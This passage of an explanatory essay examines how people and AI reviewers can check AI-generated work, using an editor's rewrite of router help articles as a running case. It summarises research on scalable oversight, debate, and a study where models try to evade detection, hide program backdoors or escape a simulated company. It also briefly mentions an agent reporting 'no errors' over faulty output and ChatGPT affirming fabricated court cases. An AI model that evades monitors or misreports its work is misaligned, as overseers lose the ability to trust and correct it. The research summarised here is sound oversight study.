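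Her list of checks will still be incomplete. She can add a check after each complaint or odd result, and if the pipeline runs for years, she may build a very good set. But if it runs only once, any check she adds afterward comes too late to help the customers harmed by the errors it would have caught.

### When the fault is rare and severe

A satisfaction score, like any measure of how often a process works, doesn't account for how serious the failures are. If readers were satisfied with every article except the 6 with reversed warnings, the score would be 99.5%. Stanford Law School points out that no industry standard defines what score is good enough.

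The usual answer is to run far more tests. StrongDM runs thousands of scenarios an hour, which would probably expose a fault that occurs once in 200 attempts if some of the scenarios include a safety warning and the judge recognizes the error. This answer is strong for code steps, which are repeatable.

For a model step, the editor still needs a check on the articles she will publish. She might judge the style from a random sample but require somebody to compare every warning with its original. If the firm runs the pipeline again next month, the check on the stripping step will work without further effort from her, but somebody will have to spend another 50 minutes comparing the new warnings with their originals.

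## Can other AI systems do the reviewing?

The editor could have another AI do those 50 minutes of comparison. She would give it each old help article with its rewrite, ask whether the meaning of any instruction had changed, and judge only the pairs it flagged. The AI would read the text she doesn't have time to read or can't read.

Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, which gives some grounds for optimism. But AI judges rated damaged documents too highly in the tests by Laban and colleagues, so a model that is good at one kind of checking may be poor at another.

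### Supervising a model that knows more than you do

The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. This is hard to study because people can't tell whether the supervision worked if they can't tell whether the system is right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described a way to study it called sandwiching, based on an earlier proposal by Cotra. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then check.

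In their own, simpler experiment, participants chatted with a model while answering multiple-choice questions, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to consult.

| Bowman and colleagues: correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
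| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. However, only ten people took part, and the researchers left out two who had beaten the model without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which reviewers of real work don't. Even so, they were often sure of wrong answers. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

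The model was much weaker than current ones, so the experiment now matters mainly for its design.

### Models that look for bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, also now of historical interest, applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it mostly on planted faults:

1. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug as if they had found it in review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic model missed it at least once in three attempts.
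2. They ranked several critiques of the altered program, with instructions to favor accurate and complete ones.
3. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that it would rank highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time when the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted.

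The critic model also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated many critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of *r* + *kn*, where *r* is the critique's predicted ranking, *n* is the number of passages it comments on, and *k* is a number the researchers set. A larger *k* selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. The researchers didn't know which balance between the two would be best.

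Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false claims. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. This supports the proposed division of labor, in which the AI searches and the person rejects its mistakes. But the programs were short, and the contractors could read code. The editor could reject a false claim about a warning, but not one about the stripping line.

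### Debates and more capable systems

A critic gives the person one side of the case, while in a debate two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge, who may know less than either, decides between them. Debate is meant to make a false claim hard to defend, because the opponent can point out what is wrong with it. If one model claimed that the stripping step removed only notices, the other could win by pointing to a single article that had lost its phone number, and the editor could check this without reading any code.

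In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI, even if they had strong beliefs beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten judgments wrong. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a carry-over.

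Results are mixed on replacing the human judge with a cheaper model. In one setting of the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. This drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for the narrower job of grading a stronger model's answers for use in training.

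*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how much it matters if the reviewer is less capable than the system it reviews, using the Elo ratings that chess players use to compare their strength. A player's expected chance of winning against an opponent rated *d* points higher is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). This is 50% for equal players and about 9% for a player 400 points behind.

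Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which one side tries to escape detection or mislead and the other tries to stop it. They rated every model separately in each role, and measured how both ratings changed with the model's general ability. From this they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Engels and colleagues: game | Estimated success of oversight |
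|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. This makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance of success each give only a 64% chance overall.

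Debate did best because more capable models judged better but were no better at misleading a judge. The models are now old and the games are simple. The overseen models were also trying to win, whereas nothing suggests that the editor's model dropped the "not" on purpose. The percentages therefore don't predict how many faults a reviewer would miss in her pipeline, but they suggest that a weaker reviewer may do well at one task and fail badly at another.

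This research is still some way from ordinary use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such oversight methods in production. It also reports no known work on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which is the problem the editor faces with 1,200 articles.

### What happens to AI reviewers' comments

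AI code review is already common. Its users most want to know what share of real faults it finds, but field studies can't measure this because nobody has a complete list of the faults in ordinary pull requests. The practitioners' writings that Agarwal and colleagues collected include two claims about performance, neither of which is an independent measurement. One practitioner claims that the review tool CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs, with 15% false positives. Another says automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under heavy load.

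Researchers can measure whether developers act on review comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025 and counted how often projects adopted the replacement code a reviewer proposed.

| Zhong and colleagues: proposed code changes | From people | From AI agents |
|---|---|---|
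| Proposed | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted (calculated) | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Number not adopted (calculated) | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |

The agents contributed about as many adopted changes as people did, but they made more than six times as many proposals that were not adopted, which is why their adoption rate was so low. Their adopted changes also tended to make the code slightly longer and more complex.

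Adoption is an imperfect measure of whether an agent's proposal was right. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted proposals from agents and found that 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary. For another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment may well have been useful. Developers may also accept an incorrect change without much thought.

How well AI review works also depends on the tool's design. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools and found that the tools' effectiveness varied widely. Developers were more likely to act on comments that were short, contained code and came from a manually requested review.

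Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that developers merged 45.2% of pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. The researchers take this as evidence that AI reviewers can't replace human ones. This evidence is weak because people may spend their time on the changes they expect to merge, and a good reviewer should stop some changes from being merged. Also, some of the "AI reviewers" were security scanners.

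The same study cites a survey by Qodo, which sells AI code review, in which 80% of pull requests received no human comment when AI review was turned on. This figure doesn't show whether those pull requests contained anything a human should have commented on.

False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 90% of reversed warnings and wrongly flags 5% of sound articles. If the editor gives it all 1,200 articles, it will flag about 5 of the 6 reversed warnings and about 60 sound articles, so only one flag in 12 will be real. If she gives it only the 150 articles whose originals contain a warning with "not" or "never", it will flag the same 5 reversed warnings but only about 7 sound articles. She could check those 12 pairs in four minutes. But if the reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each reversed warning, there is still a 47% chance that it will miss at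 least one of the 6.

### Do two reviewers miss the same faults?

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose there are 100 faults, and the first reviewer catches 70% and the second 50%. If their misses are independent, the second catches half of the 30 faults that the first missed, and 15 get through. But if they tend to miss the same faults, and the second catches only 10% of those 30, then 27 get through.

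The second reviewer could still catch 50 of the 100 faults in that case, because the first could already have found 47 of those 50. So its overall score doesn't show how much it adds. The editor could measure that by planting reversed warnings in copies of good articles and counting how many the second reviewer catches among those the first missed.

Studies of other tasks suggest that models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

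*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one, but shared mistakes make it worse.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were generally accurate. Accurate models make fewer errors, so two of them may still miss fewer faults than two weak ones. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys. But an operator shouldn't count the agreement of two good models as two separate pieces of evidence.

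None of these three studies tested reviewers of code or edited documents, so the true figure for the editor could be closer to 15 or to 27.

### Changing the model, the information or the task

Many AI reviews use the same model that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own. A model may notice in a fresh session what it overlooked while writing, but, as with tests, it may also repeat its own misreading of the request. One developer in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 professionals, overstated this risk by predicting that AI can't both write and review code, because it won't catch a mistake that it generated. A model from another company is the better choice, though the studies of shared errors suggest that this alone doesn't make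 the review much more independent.

Giving the reviewer different information may help more. For example, the original articles can expose a wrong assumption that both models would otherwise share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly recommends improving the individual model or grounding its answers in sources, rather than relying on consensus. The editor should probably also withhold the first agent's message that there were no errors, because it could steer the reviewer toward the same conclusion.

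She can also change the task. If she asks a model whether a rewrite is faithful, it may approve the rewrite because it generally resembles the original. She could instead have the model list everything the old article tells customers not to do, then do the same for the new article in a separate session. A reversed warning should appear only in the first list. Some of Bowman's participants similarly asked the model about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, which helped them spot inconsistencies.

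These are good reasons, but the studies didn't measure how much each change reduces shared misses. The argument for different information is the strongest, because even an excellent reviewer can't find a fault if the evidence is in a file it never received.

How the editor combines the answers also matters. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote. For a safety warning, the editor can check the text herself if even one model objects. This works because she can tell which model is right by reading the two sentences. Someone who doesn't know Colombian law would see that the models disagreed but couldn't tell which was right.

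### What the person still has to understand

The editor first has to tell the reviewer what to check. If she asks whether the articles are good, she may get comments on style. To direct the reviewer to the error that could hurt someone, she has to ask whether each new warning still forbids what the old one forbade. She can ask this only because she already knows that a rewrite can reverse a warning.

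She also has to judge between models that disagree. If they disagree about what the stripping step does with text below the notice, she can run the step on one article and look. Without such a test, she may believe whichever explanation is better written, as people did when Wen and colleagues' trained model defended wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human judges, concluded that people are hard to help when they can already see the output of an AI they know is usually right. One of Bowman's participants avoided this by asking the model for individual facts before asking for its answer. The editor could likewise decide what a warning must say before she reads the reviewer's verdict on it.

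The hardest part is noticing what nobody checked. A report with no findings can mean that the AI reviewer compared every article or that it opened only five. She can ask for a list of the files and questions it covered, and have a code step confirm that all 1,200 files are on it. But no program can confirm that she asked enough questions, so a changed waiting time may still go unnoticed if she didn't ask about it.

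AI reviewers rarely raise such gaps unprompted. In Zhong and colleagues' data, over 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why somebody had removed something. An AI reviewer can also ask such questions if the editor tells it to list whatever her request left undecided.

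## What should people still review, and who answers for the result?

Programs and AI reviewers can do much of the searching, but the editor still has to choose which articles to read herself. If she divides four hours evenly among the 1,200 help articles, each gets 12 seconds. She would do better to spend most of that time on the articles where a missed fault would matter most, judging by how much harm the fault could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon somebody would notice.

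### Grading the review

The first two questions can have different answers for a file and for its reader. The editor can restore the old version of an article in a minute, but doing so won't repair a router that a customer ruined by following the new version.

The third question matters because a fault keeps doing damage until somebody notices it. Suppose 20 customers read each article every day. People who can't find the repair line's number will probably complain, so the firm might learn about the 40 lost paragraphs after three days, when customers have opened those articles 2,400 times. A customer whose router stops working may never connect this with the article. If the firm takes 60 days to discover the 6 reversed warnings, customers will have opened those articles 7,200 times, three times as often as the articles with the more common fault.

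Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three formal tiers of human oversight for banks and other regulated firms whose agents write software. In the strictest tier, a person approves or changes the agent's approach before it writes any code, and a person also authorizes the finished code before it goes live. In the middle tier, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. In the lightest tier, the code goes live automatically, and people step in only if monitoring finds something unusual.

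A fixed procedure assigns each task to a tier:

1. If the code affects a function that regulators treat as strategic, such as approving loans, it goes to the strictest tier.
2. If it affects customers directly, it goes to the middle tier. Code that affects them indirectly also goes there if it involves personal data or can't be reversed.
3. If the procedure isn't confident about its information on the task, the strictest tier applies.
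4. If the code connects directly to a strategic function, it goes to the strictest tier, and if the connection is more distant, to the middle one.
5. Everything else goes to the lightest tier.

Kang claims that a task can never drop to a lighter tier by becoming riskier, but the published procedure doesn't guarantee this. An internal program that connects directly to the loan system would reach step 4 and get the strictest tier. If the same program also affected customers directly, it would stop at step 2 and get only the middle tier. The procedure also largely ignores reversibility for internal work. A payroll program that handles personal data and can't be rolled back could go live without human approval unless it were linked to a strategic function.

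Nobody has tested the scheme in real use, and Kang was still planning to consult five to eight practitioners. He estimates, from assumed figures, that firms would keep between 84% and 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. His middle estimate assumes that 70% of tasks fall into the lightest tier and keep 98% of their speed, 20% keep 85% and 10% keep 55%, which averages about 91%.

Under the scheme, a task can move to a lighter tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, if there were no anomalies, reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of the changes and compliance staff agree. Twenty clean deployments are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a process that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing them. Errors that nobody noticed wouldn't count as failures, and a low rejection rate could mean that reviewers had stopped reading the changes. Kang recognizes this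 last danger and suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something.

Giving riskier work more attention is still sensible. But because customers read the help articles, the scheme would put the editor's whole job in the middle tier, where one person approves the release, which she already planned to do. Grading each part of the job separately would help her more.

### Four hours for 1,200 articles

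The editor could divide her time like this:

| Part of the job | What a fault could do | What she checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety warnings | Serious harm that she can't undo and may not hear about | Every old warning next to its new version, in 150 articles | 50 minutes |
| Removing the notice | Inconvenience that customers will probably report | A program's list of everything else the step deleted | 20 minutes |
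| Changing the product name | Confusion that is easy to correct | A search for "Fernlink" | 1 minute |
| Plainer language elsewhere | Mostly minor harm, but some faults may stay hidden | 60 random articles, compared with the originals | 3 hours |

In total, this takes a little over four hours, whereas a quick comparison of every article would take 60. She reads all the warnings herself because even one missed reversal could hurt someone, and checks a random sample where she can tolerate a few faults.

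The first row covers only the warnings she can find. A search for "not" and "never" finds 150 articles but misses warnings such as "The case can get hot". She can also search for words like "hot" and "danger", and ask a model to suggest passages she has missed. Her grading is a first guess too. If she finds an article in the sample where "wait ten minutes" has become "wait two minutes", she should move waiting times into the group that she checks completely.

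She also needs a way to undo the changes. The pipeline worked on copies, so the originals are intact, but she should practice restoring one article on the website before she publishes the rest. Restoring the old versions gets harder once colleagues have corrected some of the new articles by hand, because putting the old folder back would erase their corrections.

She could publish 100 articles first and wait a week, so that fewer customers see any fault. Complaints might reveal the missing phone numbers before she publishes the other 1,100. They would be much less likely to reveal a reversed warning, so she should check all the warnings before publishing the first 100.

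### Why approve the plan

The editor could have avoided some of this work by agreeing on a plan with the agent before it started. One decision about a plan can cover all 1,200 files, and changing a step takes almost no effort before it has run. Users of Claude Code also reject its plans far more often than they reject its permission prompts.

She needed a more detailed plan than "tidy up the old notices." For each step, she could have asked what it was allowed to change, what it had to leave alone, how she could undo it, and what it would do to an unusual article, such as one with a paragraph below the notice. If the agent had been required to describe the result for that article, it might have noticed the problem itself. If it hadn't, she could have noticed the problem in the description.

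Approving a plan gives her something to compare the results with, though it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan or that the model step will preserve every "not". If the plan said the stripping step would remove only the notice, a program can test whether that step removed the notice and nothing else.

She should still approve each action that she couldn't undo, such as deleting the originals or emailing every customer. She is more likely to read each request if she gets three in an afternoon than if she gets 60 for actions of every kind.

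### What software projects require

Open-source projects had to write rules about this early, because anyone can send them code and volunteers have to review it. LLVM, which develops tools for building compilers, adopted its policy after what it called a rise in AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*.

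LLVM's policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review all the generated code or text before asking others to look at it. They must also be able to answer questions about it, and they remain its author and are fully accountable for it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. It strongly recommends that contributors write their own change descriptions, which should help show whether they understand the change.

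LLVM bases the rule on reviewers' time. Its guideline asks that whatever the project gains from a contribution outweigh the effort of reviewing it. Someone who submits output they haven't read leaves the checking to volunteers. The policy therefore limits how much a person can submit to what they have time to read.

GCC, another compiler project, announced a stricter policy on July 29, 2026. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines any "legally significant" contribution that contains or derives from AI-generated content. In *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, lechynte (2026) explains that this means roughly 15 lines or more, the point at which copyright starts to matter. Maintainers, who look after the project's code, may accept longer AI-generated test cases. A human who understands the changes must submit them and be ready to answer questions, and a human must decide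 whether to include them.

A contributor who fully understands 200 generated lines can therefore submit them to LLVM but normally not to GCC. Understanding the code doesn't change that, because someone can know exactly what it does without being able to tell whether the model reproduced it from a copyrighted program.

QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, has considered a position between these two. In late August 2026, QEMU's *Code provenance* still declined all AI-generated content for similar legal reasons. In May, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, had proposed allowing it where the project could easily remove it later: tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Contributors would have to contact the maintainer before sending anything else. The proposal grades contributions mainly by how easily the project could undo a copyright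 problem.

In the discussion of Bonzini's proposal, Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, was least enthusiastic about allowing AI-written documentation. He wrote that code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only "human eyeballs" protect documentation. Ideally, documentation also records what people intended the program to do, but text generated from the code can only describe what the code does. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI is very helpful for contributors who aren't native speakers of English.

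They could both be right, because correcting the grammar in a person's explanation is different from generating the explanation. But Maydell's point is a reason not to treat prose as the low-risk part of a project just because it is easy to replace. The help articles are easy to replace too, and the worst fault in the editor's pipeline is in the prose.

### What companies require

Companies can also require someone other than the author to approve a change. At Docusign, which makes software for signing and managing agreements, developers must show that they tested their code before review and label AI-assisted pull requests, according to IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*. Docusign's guidelines also include mutation testing, in which someone makes small changes to the code to see whether the tests fail. An AI agent helps review the code, but human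 reviewers remain accountable for what reaches production.

The best-known sign-off rule for AI-assisted code may not exist. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after several outages, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. But *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon said it has no such requirement. Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems let an engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

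Whether or not Amazon ever required it, sign-off by a senior engineer can add knowledge the author lacks. But the number of senior engineers doesn't grow when agents triple the number of changes. A rule about who signs off also doesn't specify what that person must check. Docusign's rule is more specific because it requires evidence that the code was tested, which the reviewer can examine.

StrongDM's team is at the other extreme and forbids human code review. Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if StrongDM's access-control software failed because of an error no human had seen. Those who might be liable include the engineers who designed the system, the company that sold the software and the provider of the AI model. The school also points out that AI-built products come with nearly the same liability disclaimers that software companies have used for decades. Customers may therefore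 bear much of the loss, even though they had no say in how the product was checked.

### What a signature means in court

Courts have been clearer about who answers for generated text, because lawyers have to sign what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, the lawyer for a passenger suing an airline over an injury, used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting filing cited court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. He wasn't admitted to practice in the New York federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing.

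Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims have a proper basis, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca hadn't read any of the cited cases and had relied on a colleague he had known for decades. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, both for failing to check the invented cases and for standing by them after the airline and the court questioned them.

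*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal, is closer to the editor's situation because the lawyer used AI to rewrite his own text. He said he wrote the briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and then ran the result through other AI systems to check for errors. He didn't read the final version before filing it. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated.

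The court ordered him to pay $10,000. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. The other side's lawyers asked for their costs, but the court refused, partly because those lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

In both cases, signing meant that the lawyers had checked the text and accepted the consequences. Neither court expected them to understand how ChatGPT works, only to look up the cited cases, which lawyers are trained to do and which takes minutes per citation. The *Noland* court also didn't accept checks by other AI systems as a substitute.

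This standard is fair because a lawyer can meet it. If the editor had to sign a statement that she had personally verified all 1,200 articles, she would need to spend weeks reading or sign something untrue. But she could honestly sign one saying that she had compared every warning a search could find and read 60 other articles.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what people who oversee certain AI systems must be able to do. The provider has to design the system so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people can:

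- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Nothing on this list requires them to read code. To understand the limitations of a model step, the editor would need to know that it can drop a "not", and to interpret the output correctly, that "no errors" means only that the program didn't crash. A separate article requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

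The law requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help them much. In the code review experiments, telling people that an AI had written the code made them spend longer on it but had little consistent effect on which code they accepted. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the law generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

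Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A pipeline that ranks job applicants would probably count, but one that rewrites help articles for a home router almost certainly would not, even though reversing a warning's meaning could do harm.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law that changed the dates entered into force on July 27, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So nobody knows yet how strictly regulators will interpret "properly understand".

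### The person who takes the blame

All these rules name a responsible person. Critics warn that this person may be blamed for a system they couldn't control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organization behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

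One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Similarly, the agent's message that it had updated all 1,200 articles with no errors reports that the program ran, but not whether the articles are right. If a customer follows a reversed warning, the firm can say that the editor approved the article.

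*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't do the job these policies give them. The policies can then make things worse, because a human's presence makes it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm and shifts blame from the people who chose to use it to frontline staff. He proposes that agencies first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

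The evidence on code and commands gives Green's argument some support. Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands, so a policy that relied on their approval would have offered little protection. The oversight is also practical to test. Before making the editor responsible, the firm could plant ten reversed warnings in copies of the articles and count how many she catches with the time and tools it plans to give her.

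The best reply to these critics is that a named person has a reason to check. If nobody answers for the articles, everyone can assume that somebody else has read them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students work with an automated aid on a simulated flight task. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on automation. This was a laboratory study, but it suggests that responsibility can improve people's checking when they are able to check.

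However, responsibility can only give the editor a motive. It doesn't give her another 56 hours or the knowledge to read the stripping line. It mainly strengthens her intention to find the faults, which is one of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues list.

The firm could therefore fairly make the editor answer for the warnings if it gives her the originals, enough time to compare them and the authority to delay publication. She could also answer for reading the list of deletions, but not for predicting them from the code. If the firm decides that she should read only 60 of the other articles, it should answer for the faults in the ones she had no time to read.
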